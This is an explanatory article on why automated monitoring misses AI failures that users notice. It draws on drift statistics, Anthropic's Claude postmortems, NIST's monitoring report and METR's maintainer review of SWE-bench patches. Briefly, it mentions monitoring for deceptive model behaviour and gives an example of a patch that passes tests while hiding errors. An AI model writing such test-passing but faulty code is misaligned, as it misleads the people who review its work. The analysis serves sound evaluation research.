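# What human feedback reveals about AI systems that automated monitoring misses

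## What automated monitoring measures and what people are asked to judge

Organisations that run AI systems have two sources of evidence about how those systems perform in use. Automated monitoring is any measurement of a running system that needs no new human judgement, such as response times, error counts, statistics on incoming data, test suites, and programs that sort or score conversations. Human feedback is the judgements people express about a system, from an angry email to a specialist's graded review. The two can conflict, as when users complain for weeks while the dashboard looks normal, or are happy with a system whose accuracy is falling.

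Organisations lean towards automated monitoring because it costs less. A computer can score every request a system handles, whereas people can judge only a small fraction and soon tire of answering questions. It therefore makes sense to automate wherever automation is good enough, but it is hard to know where it isn't and whether a better program would help.

### The layers of automated monitoring

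Operational metrics, the lowest layer of monitoring, are older than modern AI and describe a service as a piece of software, whatever it does. Cisco's *What are the Golden Signals?* lists the four that Google's engineers recommended for any large service: latency (how long a request takes), traffic (how many requests arrive), errors (how many fail) and saturation (how close the machines are to full capacity). They suit questions such as whether a site is slower than it was last week, which O'Reilly's *Monitoring distributed systems* gives as typical. None of the four measures the content of an answer, so a chatbot can give a wrong answer in 300 milliseconds without any of them showing a problem.

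Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, its outputs or the relation between them. A drift detector compares a recent batch of data with a reference batch, usually the training data or data from a period that engineers trust, and raises an alarm when the two differ by more than a set amount. Its main appeal is that engineers can use it without knowing the right answers.

Where right answers exist, engineers call them labels and can count how often the model was correct. But labels can take months or years to arrive, and most of what a chatbot writes never gets one. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a lender that takes on 100 customers with an average 5% chance of default over the next year. If the model is accurate, about five will default, but the lender has to wait twelve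 months to find out. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, puts the delay at 30 to 180 days for card fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer credit.

Some of the labels used in automated monitoring also come from people. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) notes that fraud is confirmed through a manual investigation, a chargeback or a customer's report. The accuracy shown on a fraud team's dashboard is therefore measured partly against customer complaints.

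Test suites, which the industry calls evals, avoid the wait by supplying their own questions. *AI Evals* describes each one as a check of a single behaviour on relevant examples that produces a score or a structured review. Running a fixed set of these tests outside live use is called offline evaluation, and it covers only the behaviours its writers thought to test. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, started the evals for its coding agent Claude Code with narrow matters like concision and file edits, and only later added some for over-engineering, the habit of building more than the task needs. It combines these evals with production monitoring, user research and A/B tests, which compare aggregate measures for live users who get a new version with those for users who keep the old one.

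The newest layer of automated monitoring uses classifiers to sort conversations by topic, risk or signs of trouble. Anthropic's Clio tool, for example, sorts them to find patterns of use. Many companies also use a language model instead of a human rater to grade another model's answers.

### A drift statistic worked by hand

The population stability index, or PSI, is the standard drift statistic in banking, and it is simple enough to compute on paper. Divide a feature into groups. Write *q* for a group's share of the reference data and *P* for its share now. Then

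PSI = sum over all groups of (P − q) × ln(P / q)

Suppose half of a lender's customers used to apply online and half in a branch, and now 60% apply online and 40% in a branch. The online group contributes (0.6 − 0.5) × ln(0.6/0.5) = 0.1 × 0.182 = 0.018. The branch group contributes (0.4 − 0.5) × ln(0.4/0.5) = −0.1 × −0.223 = 0.022. The PSI is the sum of the two, about 0.04.

Du Pisanie and colleagues report the usual rule of thumb that a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and anything higher means a substantial one. The monitor therefore raises no alarm here, although one customer in ten has moved from the branch to the website. The split would have to reach about 66/34 for the value to exceed 0.1, and about 74/26 for it to exceed 0.25.

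These thresholds are conventions, and they ignore sample size. A formal significance test has the opposite fault, because a large sample can make even a tiny change significant. With 100,000 customers in each sample, a move from 50/50 to 50.5/49.5 gives a p-value of 0.15% on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a common check on whether two samples come from the same distribution. That result is clearly significant, but most lenders would consider the change unimportant. The PSI for the same move is 0.0001.

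Small samples cause a different problem, false alarms. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated thirty days of monitoring in which every daily batch came from the reference data itself, so there was no drift. With 50 records a day and an alarm threshold of 0.2, the PSI raised an alarm on all thirty days. With 150 records it did so on about twelve days, and with 250 or more it almost never did. Singh used ten bins, so a batch of 50 left about five records in each, and chance alone can change a count that small by a large proportion. A team with too little traffic would soon learn to ignore this monitor, and would presumably still ignore it when real drift occurred.

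### Why alarms and harm come apart

Better thresholds would fix some of that. They would do nothing for a deeper limit, which concerns what the detector takes as its input.

*One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) separates virtual drift, a change in the inputs, from real drift, a change in the right answer for a given input. Inflation can cause real drift for a lender. This year's borrower has the same recorded income, number of credit cards and payment history as last year's, but is less likely to repay. The model gives both the same score, and the PSI is zero because every feature keeps its old distribution. Du Pisanie and colleagues warn that models predicting repayment by customers in arrears can look stable in this way while those customers, as a population, get poorer.

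Without labels, a monitor can compute only quantities derived from the inputs, such as the features, the model's score, its confidence, and the spread of its predictions. If the distribution of the inputs stays the same, so does the distribution of anything computed from them, however sophisticated the statistic.

Solozobov tested this case on 1.37 million loans from the lender Lending Club, covering eleven years. When only the relation between borrowers' features and their outcomes changed, the readings of all four label-free monitors stayed the same in every time window. This was certain in advance because none of the four takes outcomes as an input, and Solozobov presents the result as a verification of the structure. When the features changed as well, the PSI on features rose by as much as 1.84. Much real drift probably leaves some trace of this kind. Inflation, for example, changes who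 applies for loans as well as who repays them. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) counts such mixed drift as detectable. Nobody can estimate from unlabelled data how often the right answer changes without leaving a trace.

The opposite error, an alarm without harm, is easier to document. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital group in Mississauga, Ontario, taken before and after the arrival of COVID-19. Their drift detector picked up the first wave after some delay, but the classifier they monitored, which looked for 14 conditions, kept roughly the same average accuracy. They take this as a reason to run drift detectors, because an alarm can prompt a proper re-test, and that seems fair. When they artificially shifted the patient mix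 in other experiments, scores for individual conditions moved more than the averages did, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on the stable average.

In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) removed that doubt by altering the internal representation of X-ray images in directions that the classifier's last layer ignores. The classifier's outputs stayed the same to thirteen decimal places. In all six trials, a monitor on the representation raised an alarm and a monitor on the outputs did not.

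*Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026), which studies models that process radio signals, reports that an input-drift detector flagged 43% of time windows in a harmless new condition but only 13% in a badly degraded one. A monitor that estimated the model's error directly solved most of this problem, flagging 82% of harmful windows and 9% of harmless ones across all conditions.

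Often, though, estimating the error requires knowing what has changed. Leest and colleagues give the example of a music streaming service that predicts which subscribers will cancel. When recorded listening falls, people may be listening less, in which case more of them will leave, or a fault in matching two database tables may have filled in zeros for people who listen as much as ever. The recorded drop can look the same either way. One standard method for estimating accuracy without labels assumes that the population changed. When it had, the method's estimate of the F1 score (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) was off by 0.01. When the table match had failed, the estimate was off by 0.16, worse than the 0.09 error from assuming that nothing had happened. A second method, which assumes that the recording changed, was off by 0.05 after the failed match and by 0.41 after a real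 change in behaviour. An engineer could not tell from either estimate alone which change had happened.

### What people are asked

Human feedback comes in several forms, and they differ mainly in who speaks and what question, if any, that person is answering.

Users complain without being prompted when they decide that something is bad enough to write about. They describe it in their own words, so a complaint can report a failure for which the organisation has no category. But the number of complaints doesn't show how many people were affected. If forty people complain about rude replies, the total number who received them could be forty or forty thousand.

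Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are far more plentiful but much less informative. Databricks' *How to monitor the quality of your agent on production traffic* describes a dashboard that shows them beside automated quality metrics, a common arrangement. Users aren't asked a specific question, so a thumbs-down may mean that the answer was wrong, slow, or correct but unwelcome. Side-by-side preferences are a little more specific because the rater picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. This only ranks the answers, so the preferred one may still be bad.

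Other forms of feedback come from people the organisation has picked. In expert testing, a specialist follows hunches and probes the system for weaknesses. This is good for finding failures but poor for estimating how common they are. In structured review, reviewers grade a sample of outputs against written criteria, which makes the results easier to count. If two reviewers grade the same outputs, the organisation can see how far they agree. Surveys put fixed questions to a defined group and can show how widespread an opinion is if enough of the group replies.

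Unlike these methods, which all collect what people say, a user study measures what people do. To test an assistant that helps people fill in tax forms, for example, researchers might give one group the assistant and another the official guidance, hand both the same invented household's papers, and count the errors on the finished forms. They may also ask participants how confident they felt. The confidence ratings are feedback and the error count is a measure of performance, and the two can conflict within a single session. An A/B test also measures behaviour, but in live use the company seldom knows what each person was trying to do, so it relies on proxies such as return visits. In a user study, the researchers set the task, so they know what a correct form looks like.

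### Three reasons a monitor can miss something

When people notice a failure that automated monitoring missed, saying that machines "cannot detect" that sort of failure could mean three different things.

Suppose a parcel company's assistant keeps answering in English when customers write in Polish. Customers complain, but the problem doesn't appear on the dashboards. The transcripts contain both the question and the reply, so a short program could compare their languages across a million conversations. This is a gap in the metrics, because the data needed to detect the failure is available but nobody has checked it. Complaints prompt the check, but once the program exists, it will count the failures better than complaints could.

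Suppose a householder asks an assistant how to relight a boiler. The reply is accurate for the most common model, but this householder has a different one and didn't mention it. The instructions don't work, and the householder calls a plumber. The log contains only a sensible question and a correct answer, and it may be identical to the log of a neighbour whose boiler lit at the first attempt. If so, any program that takes only the log as input must give both conversations the same score. This is a gap in the data, because the log lacks a fact about the user or the setting. The lender in a time of inflation has the same kind of gap until the repayment records arrive. "Cannot detect" is a strong claim here because it is true of every possible program, though only relative to what the system records. If the assistant starts asking for the boiler's model number, part of the gap closes, and what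 remains may be an ordinary problem of building the right metric.

In a third case, a firm uses software to share out holiday shifts, and the staff find the result unfair. Someone can compute whether each person got the same number of public holidays off, which is useful to know but doesn't establish whether the staff find the roster fair. Perceived fairness is a judgement-dependent property because it consists in what the staff think. A model trained on earlier surveys might predict their opinion quite well, but if it predicts that they will find the roster fair and they do not, the model is wrong, with no further evidence needed. Automation can therefore only predict such a property, and somebody has to keep collecting fresh judgements to know whether the predictions still hold. The staff can still be wrong about what the roster contains. An employee who believes that the software gave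 her more Sundays than her colleagues may be mistaken, and anyone can check this against the roster.

### How practitioners see the problem

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field and gives some idea of which of these gaps trouble people who run AI systems. The report was written for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and appeared on 9 March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4.

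The authors held three online workshops in April and May 2025, one for federal agencies, one for outside experts and a larger one for members of NIST's AI Consortium. They report over 250 participants in total, but their attendance figures for the three events add up to 216. They also reviewed 87 papers, with a cut-off in June 2025. Two reviewers then sorted workshop statements and paper excerpts by theme. The results describe what informed people worry about, but don't measure how often monitoring fails. The workshop quotations come from notes because nobody recorded the sessions.

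Rao and colleagues arrive at six categories of monitoring:

| Category | What it asks | A difficulty that participants or papers raised |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Detecting drift; late, costly or missing labels |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Logs scattered over many machines |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and are its outputs good? | Weak understanding of what users intend and perceive |
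| Security | Can it withstand attack and misuse? | Detecting deceptive behaviour by a model |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant rules? | Keeping up with changing policy |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | No settled metrics for benefits to people |

Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop statements than of the literature, while security made up a smaller share. The authors suggest that research may be neglecting human factors. That is plausible, but the comparison is rough because they counted individual statements for the workshops and papers with at least one relevant excerpt for the literature.

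The difficulties they list under human factors include all three kinds. Participants said that organisations make too little use of the telemetry they already collect, which is a gap in the metrics. User intent is mostly a gap in the data. Rao and colleagues cite the makers of Clio, who acknowledge that the tool cannot definitively establish what a user meant. Who the users are is also mostly a gap in the data. One participant remarked that the stakes change depending on whether children, doctors or people in elder care are using a system, and a transcript may not show which. How users perceive a chatbot and how far they trust it depend on their own judgement, and the report finds that usage monitoring has not settled these questions either.

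Companies can ask users directly, but Rao and colleagues report a workshop participant's warning that users will probably ignore pop-up surveys, or that only the dissatisfied ones will answer. Suppose 5% of 10,000 users are unhappy, and one in five of them answers the survey, compared with one in a hundred of the rest. The company would receive 100 unhappy replies and 95 contented ones, so about half the replies would be unhappy even though 95% of users are satisfied. If the share of unhappy users doubled, the unhappy share of replies would rise from 51% to 69%. The company could therefore detect the increase even though the survey greatly overstates dissatisfaction, but only if response rates stayed the same, which it can't check from the replies alone. Formal reporting channels, by contrast, understate dissatisfaction. The report cites research by Dai and colleagues, which found that people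 stay quiet because reporting takes too much effort or because they don't know they can do it.

Human checking also gets harder as a system grows. Participants said it was difficult and expensive to keep people involved as a product reaches new users and sites, and one asked how human annotation should fit with models that act as judges. NIST's *New Report*, the agency's own summary, lists the balance between automated and human-validated monitoring as an open question. One answer is unlikely to suit every property. The parcel company needs a person to notice the language problem once, and a program can then do the counting, but the firm with the holiday roster will have to keep asking its staff for as long as it uses the software.

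## Faults in Claude that users reported and evaluations did not show, 2025 and 2026

Twice within nine months, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained for weeks that the answers had got worse, while the company's evaluations showed no clear decline. Both times something was wrong, and Anthropic published a detailed account of the causes. These accounts are first-hand, but they are the company's own version, and outsiders cannot check most of the figures.

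Ordinary failures take far less time to find, because a failed request adds to an error count. Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reports that on 27 November 2026 the company posted a notice about elevated errors at 10:34 UTC and announced a fix at 10:40. In the two episodes described here, most of the affected requests succeeded but returned worse answers.

### Three bugs in the serving system, August and September 2025

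Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, traces the first wave of complaints to the infrastructure that runs the models. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip and sells access through its own service, Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, so the same model can give worse answers on one chip or service than on another.

The earliest bug began on 5 August and sent some Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. Anthropic had configured those servers for an upcoming version that could take in a million tokens at once (a token is a word or part of one), and shorter requests got worse answers there. The bug initially affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which distributes requests among machines, and the proportion rose to 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code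 users had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. On Amazon Bedrock, the peak was only 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic fixed the routing on 4 September, but the fix reached other companies' platforms later.

On 25 August a misconfiguration on servers that use Google's TPU chips began to corrupt some output. The model occasionally gave a high probability to a token that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a Thai greeting, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. The problem lasted until 28 August for Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, and until 2 September for Sonnet 4.

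The last bug appeared after Anthropic's engineers tried to fix an earlier one. A model writes by computing a probability for every possible next token and picking one of the most likely. In December 2024 the engineers had found that their TPU code sometimes dropped the most likely token, and they added a patch to work around the problem. In late August 2025 they rewrote the code and removed the patch, believing they had fixed the cause. But the patch had also hidden a fault in a fast, approximate routine for finding the most likely tokens. The routine sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and configurations, and its behaviour could change when engineers switched on debugging tools. Anthropic confirmed the bug on Haiku 3.5 and later rolled back the rewrite on Opus 3 after noticing user reports consistent with the bug. It also rolled back the rewrite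 on Sonnet 4, although it never reproduced the bug there.

Users began complaining in early August, and Anthropic opened its investigation late in the month. Its usual checks were benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics, spot checks by engineers and a first release to a small group. Anthropic says these fell short partly because the evaluations were noisy and because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so it can still complete the task correctly. It adds that the bugs overlapped and caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, which made the reports look random. Complaints jumped on 29 August, the day of the load-balancing change, but nobody immediately connected the two.

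Privacy rules also slowed the search. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. For chats that people share to improve the models, Anthropic promises in *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude* that it removes the link to the user's identity before any review and gives access to only a few staff. According to the Claude Code documentation, when the tool asks how a session is going, it records only the number the user picks, whereas a report sent with the /bug command can include the transcript. These protections seem reasonable, but an engineer who has a low rating and no conversation cannot tell a corrupted answer from a disappointing one. In *Model output quality* (2025), the incident log from those weeks, Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that helped it isolate the bugs.

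### How an average hides a serious fault

An invented example shows how easily a fault of this size can disappear. Suppose an evaluator scores answers from 0 to 100, the scores have a standard deviation of 40, and a fault takes 20 points off each answer it touches. If it touches 0.8% of answers, the mean falls by 0.008 × 20 = 0.16 points. To detect that drop by comparing answers from before and after, the evaluator needs this many in each group:

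n = 2 × σ² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

σ is the standard deviation and δ is the drop in the mean. The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of catching a real drop. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) derives a related formula for two models that answer the same questions.

| Share of answers with the fault | Drop in the mean | Scored answers needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
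| 0.8% | 0.16 points | about 980,000 |
| 16% | 3.2 points | about 2,450 |
| 100% | 20 points | about 63 |

The required number of answers is inversely proportional to the square of the drop, so a fault that affects a twentieth as many answers takes 400 times as many to detect. Few organisations score a million answers to check one release. The real number is probably higher, because the formula assumes that answers are independent, and answers from one session tend to resemble each other. Such errors are common, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If the reported standard error is half the true one, a test designed to raise a false alarm 5% of the time will do so about a third of the time.

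An engineer who compared the two kinds of server with each other, instead of this week with last week, would need far fewer answers, only 63 from each kind (bottom row of the table).

Some users made a similar comparison by accident. Anthropic's routing was "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-ups were likely to go there too. If the system had chosen a new server for each request, a user who received 63 answers in an afternoon would have had an average of 0.5 bad answers at the 0.8% rate. With perfectly sticky routing, about one such user in 125 would have had 63 bad answers and the rest none. The average over all users is the same, but for the unlucky user, a bad afternoon after weeks of good ones is about as strong a signal as the 63-answer comparison. Claude's ability to recover from isolated mistakes would also have helped that user less.

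Evaluators can detect smaller declines with the same number of questions if they compare a model's answers to each question before and after a technical change. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) look only at the questions that one version got right and the other got wrong. If the change did no harm, answers should flip from right to wrong about as often as from wrong to right. In one trial, they stored part of the working memory of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, at lower precision, and accuracy on 20,282 questions fell by 0.29 percentage points. By their figures, about 850 answers flipped, and roughly 60 more went from right to wrong than the other way. The decline was significant at the 5% level in their pooled test.

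Pairing does not help if the test questions never reach the faulty machines. After the 2025 bugs, Anthropic promised to run its quality evaluations continuously on its production systems to catch errors like the misrouting. This suggests that its regular tests had not been covering those systems well.

### Three changes to Claude Code, March and April 2026

The second wave of complaints concerned Claude Code, the program that gives a model instructions, tools and a record of the session so that it can work on software. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, attributes the problems to three changes to this program. The changes also affected two related products, but not developers who called the models directly.

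On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default effort setting, which controls how long the model reasons, from high to medium. Users had complained that at high effort the new Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In internal evaluations, medium effort had scored slightly lower on intelligence but had been much faster on most tasks. Anthropic explained the change in a dialog box, and users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

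On 26 March, Anthropic released a change meant to make resuming a Claude Code session after a break more efficient. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the session's history, so the model can see why it made earlier edits. The change was supposed to clear older reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour. Because of a bug, Claude Code cleared it again on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working with less and less record of its reasons, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and make odd tool choices.

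This change had passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests (which check small pieces of code), end-to-end tests, automated verification and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. It fixed the bug on 10 April. When its engineers later ran their automated reviewer on the faulty code, with the surrounding code for context, the reviewer found the bug using Opus 4.7 but not using Opus 4.6.

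The software developer Simon Willison routinely worked in stale sessions, which Anthropic calls a corner case. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a note on the postmortem, Willison (2026) counted 11 open sessions of the kind he leaves for an hour or more, and estimated that he spent more time prompting in stale sessions than in fresh ones. Someone who works this way would encounter the bug every day, but a test that starts a new session and runs it straight through would never trigger it.

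The third change came with Opus 4.7 on 16 April, when Anthropic added a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions that Claude Code sends to the model. The line limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. The company had tested it for several weeks and found no regression in the evaluations it chose to run. During the investigation, engineers used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April.

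A drop of that size can be detected with far fewer than a million answers. In a worked example in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, 969 questions are enough to detect a three-point difference between two models that answer the same questions. The earlier tests' narrow range of tasks seems to have been a bigger problem than their size. A technical change can easily reduce quality on some kinds of task but not others. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026) reports that methods for running a model more cheaply had very different effects on quality in different domains.

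Running more evaluations also makes a false alarm more likely. If a team runs twenty independent evaluations on a harmless change, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Kübler and colleagues account for this by comparing the largest drop across the evaluations with the largest that chance alone would produce. Anthropic does not say how many evaluations it ran or how uncertain the 3% drop is, but chance is a less likely explanation because both models showed a drop.

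### Telling a real fault from the usual complaints

Anthropic had some reason to doubt the early reports. In both postmortems it describes them as hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and people complain that a model has got worse even when it hasn't. Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, considered the August 2025 incident notable because such complaints often turn out to be unfounded. In that case Anthropic had confirmed 56.5 hours of degraded answers from Opus 4.1. He also recalled Anthropic's past assurance that it does not change a model's weights (the numbers learned in training) without changing the version number. None of the faults in either episode involved a change of weights, so the assurance did not cover them.

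Chance would produce many sincere complaints. Suppose nothing has changed and a million users each compare 63 recent answers with 63 older ones, using the test above. About 2.5% of them, or 25,000 people, will find a significant decline. Retrying an old prompt also provides only weak evidence. When Kübler and colleagues reran a small Llama model or moved it to different software or hardware, between 1.3% and 2.8% of its answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, with no significant loss of accuracy.

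The Hacker News discussion *Issue*, from 6 April 2026, shows how mixed the user reports available to the company were. One user had counted the swear words in messages to Claude and found 2.1 times as many per message as in the preceding three weeks, and concluded: "Either the model has degraded, or my patience has." Several heavy users of Claude Code had noticed nothing wrong, which some attributed to breaking their work into small steps. Another user cited an independent tracker that showed no problem, but this is weak evidence, since a daily test of fifty tasks with a pass rate near half has a standard error of 7 points.

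Users who were right about the decline could be wrong about its cause. One commenter in the thread was certain that Anthropic was rationing the model's reasoning based on server load and had hidden the reasoning so that nobody would notice. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied that hiding the reasoning affected only the display. He also defended medium effort as a "sweet spot" for most users, but Anthropic dropped it as the default the next day. His reply did not mention the caching bug, which was active at the time, so the company's diagnosis was also incomplete.

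Better evidence came from users who kept their logs. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted towards editing code before researching it. InfoQ judges that the symptoms closely match the three causes Anthropic identified, though the postmortem does not confirm every claim. A change in the work Claude was given could produce a similar shift, so the audit justified an investigation but could not identify the cause.

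Nobody has established how large the decline was. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, repeats a claim by Dave Kennedy, head of the security firm TrustedSec, that his team measured a 47% drop in code quality. She also cites tests by the firm Veracode in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, against 51% for the older Opus 4.1. These figures compare models and barely differ, so they are weak evidence of faults in Claude Code. Nolan reports that Anthropic at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Some users felt "gaslit", and many suspected a shortage of computing power. The company maintained that the faults had specific technical causes.

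Similar complaints do not always lead to a comparable fault. In 2025, OpenAI investigated reports that its coding tool Codex was getting worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo and the Codex team, 2025) reported no single large problem that would explain a steady decline, but several small ones, including older hardware that performed slightly worse and a bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence in under 0.25% of sessions. Users also complained that tasks took longer, although measured latency had improved. In a few of the sessions they submitted, the model was retrying tasks with longer and longer time limits, which feels slow to a user even if every request is quick. The team also found that people were attaching more tools to Codex over time, while Codex did better with simpler setups in its evaluations. Some of the decline may therefore have come from how people were using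 it.

### Which faults a better metric would have caught

Evaluations missed most of the faults at Anthropic because of gaps in the metrics. The clearest case is the corrupted output. A program can look for Thai characters in an English answer, and Anthropic added tests for unexpected characters to its release process. Misrouting is another case. Anthropic later worked out what share of requests had gone to the wrong servers, so the routing records must have existed, and scoring answers separately by server type would have shown the loss of quality.

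The caching bug made Claude Code discard its reasoning on every turn, which also made requests miss the cache, a store of already processed text that makes repeated calls cheaper. Anthropic believes this is why some users reported reaching their usage limits unusually fast. A chart of cache misses in sessions resumed after an hour would probably have shown the bug within days, without anyone judging the quality of an answer. For the length limit, the metric already existed, but Anthropic had left it out of the set it ran before release.

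The token-selection bug is harder to classify. A component test that compared the fast routine with an exact calculation could have caught it, at least if the test used the right batch size. A stored conversation might not be enough to reveal it, because a poor choice of word looks much the same whether it came from a bug or from the randomness of sampling. Privacy limits create a different problem. Engineers are not allowed to read the conversation, so in practice they lack the evidence until the user chooses to send it. An automated check could still detect some faults in these conversations without a person reading them.

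Lowering the default effort was a different sort of problem, because Anthropic had measured the effect on both speed and capability beforehand. Its evaluations showed that medium effort was much faster and slightly less capable, but they could not show how much capability users were willing to give up for speed. Many of the users who wrote in disagreed with the company's choice. Better measurement might have helped somewhat, since an average over most tasks may have understated the loss on the hardest ones.

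It is less clear that the complaints represented users as a whole. Most people kept the medium setting even after Anthropic made the choice more visible, which could mean that they were content or that they never change defaults. Anthropic had made the original change in response to complaints that high effort was too slow. It eventually sided with users who wanted more intelligence by default and the option of lower effort for simple tasks. A survey of a random sample of users, or an A/B test of the two defaults, would have been a better guide than either set of complaints.

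### What Anthropic changed

After the 2025 bugs, Anthropic replaced the approximate token-selection routine with an exact one, despite a small loss of efficiency. It also developed evaluations that could better distinguish a working system from a broken one, and promised tools for investigating user reports without weakening privacy. These measures addressed the serving system. They may have helped Anthropic immediately rule out that system as the cause of the 2026 faults, but those faults were in the product built on top of it.

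In 2026, Anthropic said that more of its staff would use the exact public version of Claude Code, since internal versions had helped to hide the caching bug. It also said it would run a broad set of evaluations for each model on every change to the system prompt, and further test what individual lines do. Changes that might reduce the model's intelligence would also get a longer trial period and a gradual release. During a gradual release, engineers can compare sessions with and without the change, as in an A/B test, but they would still have to look separately at stale sessions to find a bug that occurs only there.

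Anthropic also asked users to keep sending reports, and credited those who used the /feedback command or posted reproducible examples with making the 2026 fixes possible. Such reports depend on someone watching the work. A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ pointed out that a drop in quality is obvious in interactive use but can go unnoticed in an automated pipeline until three tasks later.

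## Code that passes its tests but that project maintainers would not accept

The people who complained about Claude Code judged it from their own sessions, but open-source software projects judge code more formally. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for a project, reads each proposed change and decides whether to merge it into the shared code. Benchmarks for coding models use a set of tests instead, and researchers have compared maintainers' decisions with test results on the same code.

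### How SWE-bench Verified scores a patch

SWE-bench Verified, long one of the most widely used coding benchmarks, has 500 tasks from the history of twelve Python projects. In each task, the model receives an issue (a report of a bug or a missing feature) and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes a patch, a set of changes to the files. The benchmark then runs tests that failed before the developers' own fix and passed after it, which the model does not see, to check whether the patch solves the problem. It also runs tests that passed both before and after the fix, to check whether the patch breaks anything that used to work. A patch counts as correct only if it passes all of these tests.

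Suppose an issue reports that a date parser crashes on an empty string. The developer makes it return "no date" for an empty string and adds a test for this. A patch that returns "no date" whenever anything goes wrong would pass the same test. But it would also hide the error when someone enters 31 February, and it would fail the benchmark only if an older test covered impossible dates. The score also doesn't depend on whether the code is readable or follows the project's conventions.

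### METR's blind review

In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a comparison of these test scores with maintainers' decisions. It recruited four active maintainers: two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests (proposed code changes). The pull requests came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest of them Sonnet 4.5 from late 2025, and covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues.

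METR uploaded the patches to private copies of the projects so that the maintainers could review them on GitHub much as they normally would. It did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch, though they may sometimes have guessed from the style. The maintainers either accepted each patch or requested changes. If they requested changes, they gave a main reason: the patch did not solve the issue, broke other code, or had poor code quality. They also rated each patch's progress towards something they could merge, from 0 to 100%.

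METR helped the models by removing leftover debugging files and asking the maintainers to overlook the lack of tests, which these projects would normally want. Other conditions hurt the models. Each had one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and revises. The maintainers also worked without continuous integration, the automatic tests and style checks that run on a normal pull request, because METR could not keep it running on old versions of the code. They knew only that the patches had passed an automated grader.

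METR counted every patch that failed the tests as one the maintainers would have rejected. This seems fair, because a check of 31 failing patches for 27 issues found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid fix.

### Allowing for noise in the maintainers' decisions

A maintainer can reject a good patch, so METR also had the maintainers review 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. They accepted only 68%. METR treats this rate as a perfect score and divides each model's acceptance rate by it. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 0.34 / 0.68 = 50%. The test scores need no adjustment because every human patch passes the tests.

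Maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 34.9 percentage points below the test score before the adjustment and 24.2 points below it afterward, with a standard error of 2.7 for the adjusted gap. Since the adjustment divides the raw acceptance rate by 0.68, these gaps imply an average test score of about 58% and a raw acceptance rate of about 23%, which the adjustment raises to 33%. Even after this allowance for noise, maintainers would reject somewhat under half of the patches that pass the tests.

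METR's standard error leaves out the uncertainty in the baseline, which is considerable with only 47 patches. A 95% interval for the 68% baseline runs from about 55% to 81%. The gap would be about 16 points with a 55% baseline and 30 points with an 81% baseline, so there is a gap at both ends of the interval, but its size is less certain than the published error indicates.

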